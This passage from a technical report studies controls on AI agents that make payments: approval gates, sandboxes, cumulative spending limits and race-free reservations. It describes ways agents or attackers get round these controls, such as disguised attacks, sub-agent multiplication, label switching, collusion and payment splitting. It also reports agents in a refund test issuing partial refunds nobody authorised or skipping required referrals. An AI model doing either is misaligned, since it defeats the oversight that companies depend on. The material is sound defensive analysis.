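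Most of the wrongly denied tasks were denied because the gate allowed work in the agent's workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the current working directory. Jing's model of the sandbox originally denied 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks. Five of these only read files, which the real sandbox permits, leaving six genuine denials, or 11.1% of the ordinary tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% interval is wide, from 5.2% to 22.2%.

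### The sandbox in practice

The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Five of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because none of those five was among the five that the model predicted would succeed.

One of the five deleted a file outside the workspace. In the model, a sandbox that blocks writes to a location also blocks deletions there, but the real sandbox restricted deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. A separate comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox is useful. Of the 88 attacks that Jing could run both with and without the sandbox, 45 ran only without it and none ran only with it.

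### Telling the model to ask first

A much simpler approach is to instruct the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and had each judge 150 cases five times. By majority vote over the five attempts, Claude let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Claude failed to carry out one of 30 ordinary tasks, and the other two models carried out all 30.

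Those attack figures make the models look worse than they would if a person were available to answer their requests for approval. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent acting alone might approve its own request. A model that followed the instruction and asked therefore counted as letting the attack through. Jing applied the same rule to the gate, so the comparison is consistent, but the figures don't show how often the models would have acted without asking.

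The samples also differ. Jing tested the gate on 117 disguised attacks and 54 ordinary tasks, and the models on 59 and 30. Each case was run once through the gate and five times through the models, and an answer that Jing's program couldn't interpret counted against the model as an action not carried out. Jing therefore treats the comparison as indicating only the direction of the difference and doesn't run a statistical test on it.

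The models' inconsistency is a stronger reason not to rely on the instruction. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, they gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A fixed rule in a gate always gives the same answer for the same action under the same policy.

### Four defects that testing revealed

Jing's tests found four defects that design reviews had missed, including two that directly affected approvals. An early version checked the digest of the request but not of the file it named, so an agent could swap the file after approval. In two of seven such tests, the system deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied the approval to the file's contents, none of the seven ran.

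Another version did not limit each approval to one use, and it blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. Adding that limit raised the figure to 100%. The executor itself now records each use, because a separate component might fail and leave the approval valid.

A third defect was a programming error that caused two types of structured request to fail every time. The system treated each failure as a denial, so it looked stricter and safer than it was to anyone who checked only the number of denials.

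The fourth concerned the ledger. When several processes wrote to it at once, some records disappeared without warning.

| Processes writing at once | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

Jing fixed this by adding a lock that lets only one process write at a time and making sure each record reaches the disk. Each write then took about four and a half times as long. The delay is worthwhile because if the record that marks an approval as used is lost, the approval may still pass a later check. Parallel writes can corrupt a running total in much the same way.

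Approval lookups also slowed as the ledger grew. With 50,000 entries, which a few hundred decisions a day would produce within a month or two, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end of the ledger cut this to under one millisecond, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds.

The study has one author and used one Windows computer. Most results record what the gate permitted, not what happened when a command ran. Jing also left out agents that work together against the system, a serious omission for separation of duty. If Omar's agent colludes with another agent by approving a false invoice, the executor will find a valid, unused approval with a matching digest and pay the invoice.

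### When a payment fails or circumstances change

The executor has to mark an approval as used either before or after it makes the payment. If it waits until afterwards and crashes in between, the approval remains valid and the company may pay twice. If it marks the approval first and then crashes, the approval is used up and the supplier may not have been paid, but this is easier to fix than a double payment.

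*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, takes this approach. It includes a proof that every protected call uses up one unused permit for its exact operation and arguments, even if the call then fails. In Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch, an approval also stays used after a crash, so a retry needs a new one.

Sometimes the executor can't tell whether a payment succeeded because the bank's confirmation never arrived. Bindschaedler and colleagues let it retry with an idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. They derive the key from the approval record, so every retry under that approval has the same key. If the bank supports such keys, an agent that sent the same $450 payment twelve times because it received no confirmation would pay only once.

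An approval can also go out of date while the action stays the same. For example, the company might block a supplier after Omar approves its invoice but before the payment runs. The digest would still match, because the amount and account haven't changed. Zhang and colleagues also tie each approval to the current state of the task, so blocking the supplier invalidates the approval. The company must work out in advance everything the decision depends on and include it in that state.

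Even an approved action can have effects that nobody approved. Zhang and colleagues describe a database that automatically sends a notification whenever an invoice changes to "paid". EffectMatch makes such changes provisionally, compares all of them with what the application approved, and cancels them if they differ. In tests with deliberately added faults, it rejected all 27 incorrect results in three database tasks and all 117 in twelve business tasks. A company usually can't hold a bank transfer open for inspection this way, so it can only check the result afterwards and stop any later steps that depend on it.

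### Approving several actions at once

If each approval covers one exact action, twelve payments need twelve approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveys 15 agent systems. Most ask the user to approve individual commands or calls, but some also let the user grant permission for a whole session.

*Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, also reduces the number of prompts. When a call goes beyond what the task's policy allows, its monitor normally shows the exact call to the user, who can approve it once. If all the call's inputs come from trusted sources, the monitor approves it without asking. This approval still covers only that exact call and works only once, but it wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires a second person to review the action.

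EU payment law allows a person to approve a batch of payments with one authentication code, which must be specific to the total and the payees. If Omar approved the twelve payments this way, his code would be valid only for a total of $5,400 to the accounts he had agreed to.

Kodathala and colleagues allow a more flexible grant that also covers similar future actions. The amount can vary up to a limit, and some free text can vary too, but the recipient and the account are fixed. The grant also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a limit on the total. In their simulations, when the approver read the main details but sometimes missed a changed recipient, the grant reduced the success rate of attacks that tried to redirect an action to a new recipient from 20% to zero. When the approver accepted 30% of requests without reading them, the success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because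 one careless approval also covered the later uses.

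## Rules that limit total exposure: what is counted, for whom and over what period

A cumulative-exposure rule limits the total, whereas an approval for one exact payment doesn't limit how many payments follow. How much the rule protects the company depends on what the gate adds up, whose actions it combines and when it resets the total.

### The rule and its settings

For each earlier action *i*, the ledger holds an exposure *e*(*i*), a scope key *k*(*i*) and a time. The exposure is the amount at risk. The scope key is the identity or object whose total the action counts towards, such as an agent or a payee. When an agent requests action *a*, the gate allows it only if

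*e*(*a*) + Σ *e*(*i*) ≤ *L*,

where the sum covers every earlier action *i* in the current window that has the same scope key as *a*. The company has to choose the unit of exposure, the scope key, the window, the limit *L* and what the gate does with an action that would exceed it.

With *L* = $2,000 a day, the gate stops the fifth payment of $450, as before, but still allows a payment of $200.

The sum has to include the requested action. If the gate checked only the earlier payments, they would total $1,800, which is under the limit, and it would allow the fifth. If a single payment can be as large as *c*, this weaker check lets the total reach *L* + *c*, or $2,500 with the company's $500 cap. *Low-value transactions*, Article 16 of the EU regulation on customer authentication, uses the weaker check. It lets a payment provider skip strong authentication, such as a password combined with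 a code sent to the customer's phone, for an online payment of up to €30. One condition is that the customer's previous payments since the last authentication total no more than €100. Read literally, this allows a customer who has already spent exactly €100 to spend another €30.

### Requested, completed and returned payments

Even when a limit is set in money, the company has to decide when a payment starts to count. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced this question in 2010 when it adopted its market access rule, which covers stockbrokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers' controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a preset threshold "in the aggregate".

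The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to count orders towards exposure limits when they enter them, including open orders that have not yet traded. It rejects a commenter's proposal to count only completed trades, because a fast system can create large exposures very quickly. Under that proposal, the controls would have blocked new orders only after trades had exceeded the limit.

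Counting every open order in full can greatly overstate the risk, since some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders. The SEC therefore lets a broker count open orders in proportion to the likelihood that they will trade, if the broker keeps checking its estimates. The same problem arises with a purchasing agent that bids $450 in each of twenty auctions and expects to win one. If the company counts the bids in full, they total $9,000, and a $2,000 limit allows only four at a time. If it counts each bid at 5%, they total $450 and all twenty are allowed, but the company owes $9,000 if the agent wins every auction.

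The company also has to decide whether to subtract money that comes back from the total. MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, which describes a spending limit for a cryptocurrency wallet that agents can use, doesn't subtract it. If an agent swaps $10 of one currency for a second and then that for a third, MetaMask counts $20 of outflow, although the wallet still holds about $10. This stops some harmless actions, but it means incoming money can't offset a loss in the total. For supplier payments, a reasonable compromise is to subtract a payment only after the bank confirms that it has returned that exact payment.

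### Whose actions to add together

If the gate keeps a separate total for each agent, *n* agents with a limit of *L* each can together spend *nL*. An agent that starts a hundred sub-agents, each with a limit of $2,000, can spend $200,000 through them. Keeping one total per owner removes the advantage of starting more agents, but only if the gate can identify each agent's owner.

American banks face a similar problem with cash deposits. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer can divide the money to avoid a report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count together.

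The phrase "by or on behalf of" means that cash is totalled both for the person who hands it over and for the person or business it belongs to. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, gives an example of the first. A person deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in their employer's account. The bank must report $11,000 if it knows that the same person made both deposits, even though the money belongs to two parties.

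Deciding whether to count two businesses as one requires more judgment. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have the same owner. A bank can set that presumption aside if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. In FinCEN's example, an employee of Company A deposits $6,000 and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000. The bank has already determined that the two companies are not independent, so it adds the deposits together and reports $11,000.

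A gate should presume that agents with the same owner share a total, unless the company has a reason to separate them. This presumption suits agents better than companies because an agent can start another in seconds, whereas setting up a company takes some effort and leaves a public record.

The US rule also covers only what a bank knows. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) draws on research that followed organisations through years of data breach records. When an organisation's identifier changed or failed to match, its history was split into several incomplete records. Records of agent purchases have the same weakness. A shop may recognise the company that provides an agent without knowing which agent is buying, while the payment service may label the same customer differently. Each would then keep a total that matches its own records but is lower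 than what the agent spent overall.

A questioner asked the EBA, the EU's banking authority, about a similar difficulty with contactless payments. EU rules apply the running total to each payment instrument separately, but one account can have several cards, and a customer can register one card on several phones and watches. If each of three devices counted as a separate instrument, a €150 limit would allow €450.

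### When the total starts again

If the window is a fixed calendar day, every total resets at midnight. An agent can make four payments of $450 at 11:50 p.m. and four more at 12:05 a.m., spending $3,600 in 15 minutes. By adding smaller payments, it could spend almost twice the daily limit (2*L*) within minutes. A rolling window covers the previous 24 hours, so the second four payments would fail.

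| Limit of $2,000 | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 30-day period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar day | $4,000 | $62,000 |
| Rolling 24 hours | $2,000 | $60,000 |

The choice of window makes little difference over a month. A rolling window mainly prevents a fast loss, which matters more with agents than with clerks. But it requires the gate to store the time and amount of every recent payment instead of one number. A rolling window also blocks some ordinary work. If an agent pays $1,800 of invoices at 10 a.m. on Monday, it can't pay another $450 at 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

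The US cash rule has a fixed window with one adjustment. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day, so a customer can't treat Saturday, Sunday and Monday as three separate windows. But somebody who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays under the threshold both times. A neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) addresses this by forbidding people to structure transactions to evade a report. A gate can't enforce that ban by adding up amounts, because the ban depends on purpose, though a longer history may show the pattern.

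The EU exemption for small online payments uses another kind of window, which restarts whenever the customer authenticates, so it limits spending between authentications however far apart they are. A company could similarly let an agent spend up to $2,000 after each human review, with further payments blocked until the next one. This protection is weaker if the user confirms every prompt without reading it, because each confirmation still resets the total.

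Article 16 lets a provider count payments and stop at five instead of applying the €100 limit. The EBA explains that a provider applies either the amount or the number, not both. A provider that counts payments can therefore allow five of €30, totalling €150, while one that adds up amounts can allow a hundred payments of €1. Applying both limits would prevent both results. There is little reason not to do this in a gate for agents, since a burst of tiny payments is often a sign of a fault.

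The EU is revising its payment law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Under that text, a purchase that an agent makes at the customer's request would not count as a merchant-initiated payment, so it could not skip strong authentication on that basis (Berryman, 2026, *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*). Payments under a standing mandate that the customer gives to the merchant would still count as merchant-initiated.

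### Choosing the limit and responding to it

If false payments could go undetected for *N* windows, the company could lose *N* × *L* before somebody notices, where *L* is the limit per window. With a limit of $2,000 a day, a company that reviews its accounts every five working days can lose $10,000. Halving the limit would reduce this to $5,000, but if the company has $1,800 of genuine invoices on an ordinary day, the gate would stop nearly half of that amount. More frequent reviews would reduce the possible loss without stopping genuine invoices.

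The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leave the threshold to each broker's business judgment, but the broker must be able to show why it chose that threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure and how it checks that the threshold remains appropriate. A limit of $1 million a day on an agent that normally pays $1,800 would meet the formula but fail this test.

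When an action would exceed the limit, the gate can refuse it, ask a person to approve it, or delay it. Only refusal makes *L* a firm bound. If the gate asks for approval, the total can grow as far as the approver allows, so the approver needs to see the day's total as well as the payment. The gate should also add approved payments to the total. Otherwise the agent could spend the remaining $200 without further approval.

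FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes good practice for "soft blocks", which staff can release. The employee who releases an order records the reason, and a supervisor reviews those reasons separately. FINRA also recommends that firms document and approve temporary increases in a limit and make sure the original limit is restored afterwards. If somebody raises an agent's daily limit to $6,000 for the end of the month and forgets to lower it, an attacker can take three times as much on every later day.

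A delay gives people time to check whether an invoice is genuine. Under a limit of $2,000 a day, the twelve payments of $450 would take three days instead of a few seconds. To control the cost of running agents, Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* advises developers to slow an agent down as it approaches its daily budget and to stop it only when a session is running out of control. The US cash rule is milder than any of these because the bank accepts the deposit and files a report.

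### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a program at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 by repeatedly sending orders that it had already filled. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old part of the program had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether the old code still worked without it.

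Seven years later, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. On that server, a setting meant to turn on a new feature instead turned on the old code. The server then sent orders continuously because it received no signal that they had been filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that they had been, but the information never reached the router. An agent that repeats a payment because it receives no confirmation fails in the same way.

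In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Subtracting one kind of exposure from another can understate the risk. Here the difference is only $350 million, but Knight could lose money on both sets of shares, so the amount at risk was closer to their sum, $6.65 billion.

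Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, less than a three-thousandth of that sum, but hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent orders. Staff had to monitor positions on a screen that didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but the router kept trading. While trying to fix the fault, technicians removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made them run the old code too.

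The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, partly because it had not linked its thresholds to order entry. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case under the rule. A running total on a dashboard would likewise make the accounts-payable company feel protected without stopping any payments.

### Several limits at once

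No single type of spending limit prevents every kind of overspending. A limit on each agent doesn't cap what an owner's agents spend together, and a limit on only the owner's total lets one faulty agent use up the budget they share. A company can apply several limits and allow a payment only if it fits within all of them.

Suppose Ruth owns ten agents, and the company sets daily limits of $2,000 for each agent, $6,000 for each owner and $1,000 for each payee.

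| Limits in force | Most that one false supplier can receive in a day | Most that Ruth's agents can spend in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Agent and owner | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Agent, owner and payee | $1,000 | $6,000 |

An attacker who controls *n* of Ruth's agents and has invented *m* suppliers can take no more in a day than the smallest of *n* × $2,000, $6,000 and *m* × $1,000. With six false suppliers, the payee limit no longer helps. The limit works best when someone other than the paying agent must approve new suppliers, which is a separation-of-duty rule.

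Each added limit also stops genuine payments. If a supplier sends three real invoices for $450 on the same day, the third would bring the supplier's total to $1,350, so it has to wait. At the end of the month, each of Ruth's ten agents might have $800 of invoices to pay. That is well within each agent's own limit, but together they need $8,000 and can spend only $6,000, so $2,000 of genuine invoices go unpaid that day. Three hijacked agents could also spend the whole $6,000 and leave the other seven unable to pay anyone, and without the limit on each agent, a single hijacked agent could spend it all.

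A company can avoid tracking a shared running total by dividing the limit in advance. The SEC allows brokers to do this. If a customer has a limit of $1,000,000 and trades on five exchanges, the broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each. The broker can't then raise the limit at one exchange just because the customer has spent nothing at the others. Because the five limits add up to the total, simultaneous requests on different exchanges can't exceed it, even though each exchange's spending is counted separately.

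The drawback of dividing a limit is that part of it can go unused. A customer can't place $300,000 of orders on one exchange, even with no orders anywhere else. If the company divided Ruth's $6,000 equally among the ten agents, each would get $600. Each could pay one $450 invoice but not a second, so together they would pay at most $4,500 of such invoices and leave at least $1,500 unused.

Separate counters give much less protection if their counts aren't combined into the total being limited. SEC staff require brokers with several stand-alone control systems to coordinate them. FINRA still finds firms that rely too heavily on such systems and don't consider them together. For example, some don't add up one customer's messages across different connections and trading venues.

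Limits can also cover several periods. AWS recommends separate budgets for each cycle of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day. The cycle budget catches a runaway loop, the task budget catches a single request that generates too much work, and the daily budget catches heavy use that continues for hours. For payments, longer periods are more useful. Adding a monthly limit of $15,000 to the daily limit of $2,000 would reduce the possible loss over twenty working days from $40,000 to $15,000.

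### A refund test

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how agents behave under a cap on single payments. They work for Skilder, whose software gives an agent its tools only after it takes on a role, and they ran the tests on a simulation of that software. In one test, a user demanded an immediate $1,200 refund for a customer, but the agent's role allowed refunds of up to $500 per call. The correct response was to refund nothing and refer the request to a person.

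In 60 trials, ten for each of six models, no refund above $500 went through. When the same models had direct access to a refund tool with no cap, they issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. But only one request for more than $500 reached the cap. It came from the small model Ministral 3 14B, and the simulation blocked it.

In nine trials, the agent issued a partial refund of exactly $500 that the customer had not agreed to. Qwen 3.5 did this seven times and Ministral twice. In another three trials, the agent made no refund but failed to complete the referral or tell the user about it. The agents handled the other 48 of the 60 trials correctly.

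The nine refunds happened in nine separate trials. No agent built up the full $1,200 in pieces, so the test doesn't show how often agents split payments. The per-refund cap would have allowed a split, since refunds of $500, $500 and $200 each fall within it. A $500 limit on each customer's running total would have stopped the second refund.

A running total would not have stopped any of the nine refunds that occurred, because each was the first in its trial and within the limit. The refunds were wrong because of what had happened earlier in the conversation. Stettler and colleagues suggest requiring a record that the customer has accepted the partial refund or that a manager has authorised it.

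In another scenario with a similar rule, an agent had to open a ticket, offer an extension and then offer a credit before giving a refund. Among agents with direct access to every tool, 9 of 30 gave the refund too early. None did when a gate checked the sequence. Some agents didn't recover after the gate refused them, but the number of trials that ended correctly still rose from 20 to 27 of 30.

### Records, deletions and permissions

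A gate can use the same formula to count things other than money, such as customer records disclosed, files deleted or permissions granted. The formula assumes that the harm from two actions is the sum of the harm from each. This is true of two false payments of $450, which together cost $900, but it is often untrue of other actions.

| Two actions | Simple count | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
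| Send the same 100 customer records to one auditor twice | 200 records | The auditor has 100 records |
| Send a list of staff numbers with names, then one of staff numbers with salaries | Two lists | The recipient can work out each person's salary |
| Delete a file, then its only backup | Two files | The data is lost, though either deletion alone would have left a copy |
| Let an agent record invoices, then let it approve them | Two permissions | The agent can approve its own false invoice |

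When the sum overstates the harm, as with the repeated records, the rule is still safe but blocks more than it needs to. The gate can correct this by counting distinct records. A numerical limit can give a false sense of safety if the sum understates the harm. For example, a limit of ten deletions a day allows an agent to delete five important files and their backups. Lowering the limit enough to prevent this would also block routine work, so the company needs a rule about the combination, such as one that forbids deleting a file's last remaining copy. Separation of duty is this kind of rule applied to permissions.

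Items also differ in importance. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database each add one to a count of deleted items. A company can assign weights, for example 1 for a temporary file and 1,000 for a database, but it has to choose them by judgment, and poorly chosen weights make the total less meaningful.

The time window needs more care for disclosures than for spending, because a company can usually recover a day's loss from later income, but a recipient keeps the records it receives. Under a limit of 100 new records a day, an agent can send an outsider a database of 20,000 customers in 200 days. For disclosures, the scope key should therefore include the recipient, and the total should never reset. An administrator can revoke permissions, so the natural total for them is the number an agent holds now, as long as the gate also records what the agent did with the ones it has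 lost.

### The privacy budget

Mathematicians have proved that adding up disclosures gives a safe limit in one setting, differential privacy. This method protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to the answer to each statistical question, so that nobody can tell with much confidence whether any particular person's data was included.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A method *M* of answering questions has a privacy loss of at most *ε* if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

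Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an answer reveals very little about anyone.

Now suppose an agent asks two questions, with privacy losses of *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, and the system adds fresh noise to each answer. The probability of getting a particular pair of answers is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. One person's data can change the first by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*₁ and the second by at most *e*^*ε*₂. It can therefore change the probability of the pair by at most

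*e*^*ε*₁ × *e*^*ε*₂ = *e*^(*ε*₁ + *ε*₂).

The losses add up over any number of questions, even when the agent chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. A gate with a total budget of 1 can allow ten questions with a loss of 0.1 each, and no combination of the ten answers can change the odds by more than a factor of *e*, about 2.7. A limit on the number of customer records gives no such guarantee, because two lists that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when somebody joins them.

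The sum is an upper limit on total exposure, so a gate that simply adds will never underestimate it. For a long series of questions, a more precise calculation would let the gate allow more of them.

The proof can also be used to calculate how much a poor window or scope key weakens the protection. If the company restores the full budget of 1 every day, the total after 30 days is 30, and the factor is *e*³⁰, or about ten trillion, which gives no practical protection. If each of ten agents has its own budget of 1 and they pool their answers, the total is 10. The budget should therefore apply to the dataset, across all agents, for as long as the dataset exists. The budget covers only noisy answers. An exact copy of an invoice row has no finite *ε*, so the gate has to control raw exports another way.

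### What current products count

Several companies sell spending limits for agents, but they measure different things. MetaMask makes a cryptocurrency wallet, Fireblocks provides custody of digital assets for businesses, and Cloudflare runs a gateway between applications and AI models. The table compares MetaMask's limit, Fireblocks's controls and the limits described in Cloudflare's *Spend limits*.

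| | MetaMask | Fireblocks | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Estimated dollar value leaving the wallet | Amount of each payment the agent asks to sign | Estimated cost of calls to AI models |
| Scope key | Wallet | Agent's account, if each agent has its own | Any mix of provider, model and labels such as agent or user |
| Window | Rolling 24 hours | An hour or a day | Fixed or rolling |
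| At the limit | Asks the user to confirm with a second factor | Rejects the payment | Blocks the call or switches to a cheaper model |

Cloudflare's limit caps the cost of running an agent but doesn't restrict what the agent does. The accounts-payable agent could pay out $5,400 while adding only a few cents of model calls to Cloudflare's total. The limit is useful against an agent stuck in a loop, but a company that relied on it to control payments would have no limit on them.

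Cloudflare also records the cost of a call only after the call finishes, so a burst of simultaneous calls can briefly exceed the budget. A developer can give every agent its own budget by attaching an agent label to each request, but an agent that can choose its label can start a new budget at any time by changing the label. Cloudflare offers a safer option for users who sign in through its access service, in which Cloudflare, rather than the agent, adds the user's identifier to the request.

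MetaMask comes closest to the formula. It simulates each transaction, estimates the value that would leave the wallet and checks that estimate together with the value that left in the last 24 hours. Transfers, swaps and deposits count towards the total, but it currently excludes permissions an agent signs to let someone else withdraw money later. MetaMask warns that the total can be imprecise for transactions that don't pass through its servers, and advises users to rely on lists of approved recipients when it can't simulate a transaction.

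When a transaction would exceed the limit, MetaMask may prompt the user to set a new one. A user who wants to finish a single purchase could also raise the limit for every later day. FINRA describes the same problem with temporary limit increases at brokers.

A company's agents pay for online services by asking Fireblocks to sign an authorisation, and Fireblocks checks each request against the company's rules before signing. The company can cap single payments, for example at one dollar, limit the total for each hour or day, and require a person to approve large amounts. The spending limits aren't in the agent's code, so someone who takes over the agent's computer can't remove them by changing that code.

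Fireblocks recommends a second control that needs no counter: the company gives each agent its own account and keeps only a small working budget in it. If the account holds $2,000, the agent can't spend more, even if somebody has set the other rules wrongly. The balance limits the agent's total spending until the company adds money, however long that takes. This protects against mistakes in the ledger as well as mistakes by the agent, but ten agents with $2,000 each can still lose $20,000, and each automatic refill puts more money at risk. Fireblocks also advises companies to require two approvers for any change to the spending rules, so that nobody can raise a limit alone.

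## Keeping the running total correct

A limit protects the company only if the gate checks an up-to-date total. Suppose the company's agents have spent $1,800 of a $2,000 daily limit, and two of them each request a $150 payment at the same moment. If the gate handles the requests in parallel, each check reads $1,800 from the ledger, adds $150, gets $1,950 and allows the payment. The company has then spent $2,100, although the gate applied the right rule both times.

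Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on timing. The overshoot grows with the number of simultaneous requests, so ten payments of $150 would bring the total to $3,300. The overshoot may also go unrecorded. If each process saves the total it calculated, each save replaces the one before, so the ledger shows $1,950 and leaves room for another $50.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the race with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units for language model calls, each of which used 23 units. Each sub-agent checked the budget, made its call and then recorded the units used. In each of 30 trials, all three passed the check and together used 69 units. When a lock combined checking the budget and reserving units into one step, no trial exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure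 how often it occurs. Khan also collected 110 reports of overspending or missing budget controls in agent software and assigned 11 to this kind of delegation, though a second reader agreed only moderately with the categories.

A total can also lag behind actual spending. The payments company Stripe lets businesses issue cards with spending limits, and its *Issuing for agents* offers the same limits for agents. But *Issuing spending controls* warns that a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total. If an agent makes ten purchases of $450 in that time, a $2,000 limit may not stop it from spending $4,500. Stripe also lets a business use its own program to approve or decline each purchase, and that program could keep a stricter total.

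### Reserving before paying

The gate can prevent the race by counting a payment before making it, much as the SEC requires brokers to count each order when they enter it. It checks the limit and reserves the amount in one indivisible step, so no other request can read the total in between. In the following outline, "spent" is money that has left the account and "reserved" is money set aside for payments in progress.

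```
in one indivisible step:
    if the ledger already has this key: resume that payment
    if spent + reserved + amount > limit: refuse and stop
    add amount to reserved
    save the key, the amount and the state "reserved"

send the payment to the bank with the key

if the bank confirms the payment:
    in one step: move amount from reserved to spent
if the bank confirms that it has not paid and never will:
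    in one step: subtract amount from reserved
otherwise:
    keep the reservation and find out what happened
```

The first $150 request to arrive now raises the reserved amount to $150. The second would bring the total to $1,800 + $150 + $150 = $2,100, so the gate refuses it. A check that reserves nothing can let both requests through, even if it runs just before the payment. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, provides checks with and without a reservation, and treats only the reservation as a claim on the budget.

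The gate could instead lock the whole total until each payment finishes, but then one slow bank transfer would hold up every other agent. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) solves this problem for databases by setting aside only the amount requested. The database then tracks the lowest and highest values the balance could take. After the first $150 reservation, the remaining budget will be $50 if the payment succeeds and $200 if it fails. The database allows a new request only if it fits within the lower figure.

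A request for $100 would therefore fail, even though it might fit a minute later. O'Neil recommends reporting the failure at once, because requests that wait for one another can get stuck. The failure message can include a note that a later attempt may succeed. O'Neil expects such cases to be rare in most businesses, since they arise only when the balance is nearly used up.

The method also suits payments that need a person's approval. If the gate reserves the money before it asks Omar, other agents can't use up the budget while he decides. But pending requests tie up budget for payments he may refuse, so each request needs a deadline. The gate can safely release the money at the deadline if it also cancels the request, because it hasn't yet sent anything to the bank.

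When the final cost is unknown, the gate has to reserve the most the action could cost and return the unspent part afterwards. Khan's locked version reserved 31 units for each 23-unit call. Two reservations would have come to 62, so the program admitted only one sub-agent, although two calls would have cost 46. Across a larger set of calls, Khan's default estimates averaged about six times the actual cost. Underestimates are more dangerous. Stripe warns that tips and fees added after a purchase can take a card past its limit, and says the limits no longer apply when the merchant collects the money. If no one can enforce a maximum charge, a reservation makes overspending less likely but can't rule it out.

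### Which way each failure errs

An error in the total can let the company spend too much or stop it from paying genuine invoices. The table shows how each failure can do this.

| Failure | What the gate should do | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses the payment | Release the reservation | Blocking, if the reservation stays |
| The bank's reply is lost | Keep the reservation and ask the bank | Blocking while the gate waits; overspending if it releases the money and the payment went through |
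| The process crashes after paying | On restart, find the saved reservation and ask the bank | Overspending, if the reservation was only in memory |
| Nobody confirms or releases a reservation | Keep it until somebody establishes the outcome | Blocking, for as long as it stays |

Releasing stuck reservations after a fixed time, say ten minutes, can let agents exceed the budget. Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. A coordinator has a budget of two paid actions and gives one each to workers A and B. B uses its action. A sends its request, but the reply is lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has died and gives its action to B, which uses it. Then A's original request completes, and the workers have performed three actions on a budget of two.

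A longer timeout doesn't fix this, because after any wait, a request that never arrived looks the same as one that is still on its way or whose reply was lost. Zhu and Wang therefore return the money to the budget only when the receiving service proves that it hasn't accepted the request and can no longer accept it. Until then, the amount counts as uncertain, and an administrator can write it off but can't return it to the budget. At every moment, the available, moving, reserved, uncertain, spent and written-off amounts add up to the original budget.

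A small prototype stayed within budget in all ten test scenarios, even though its processes were killed nine times, including after an action had taken effect but before the reply. When the prototype was changed to return money to the budget after a timeout, the checker detected overspending. The guarantee depends on a cooperative service that can report what it did, and on agents having no other route to that service.

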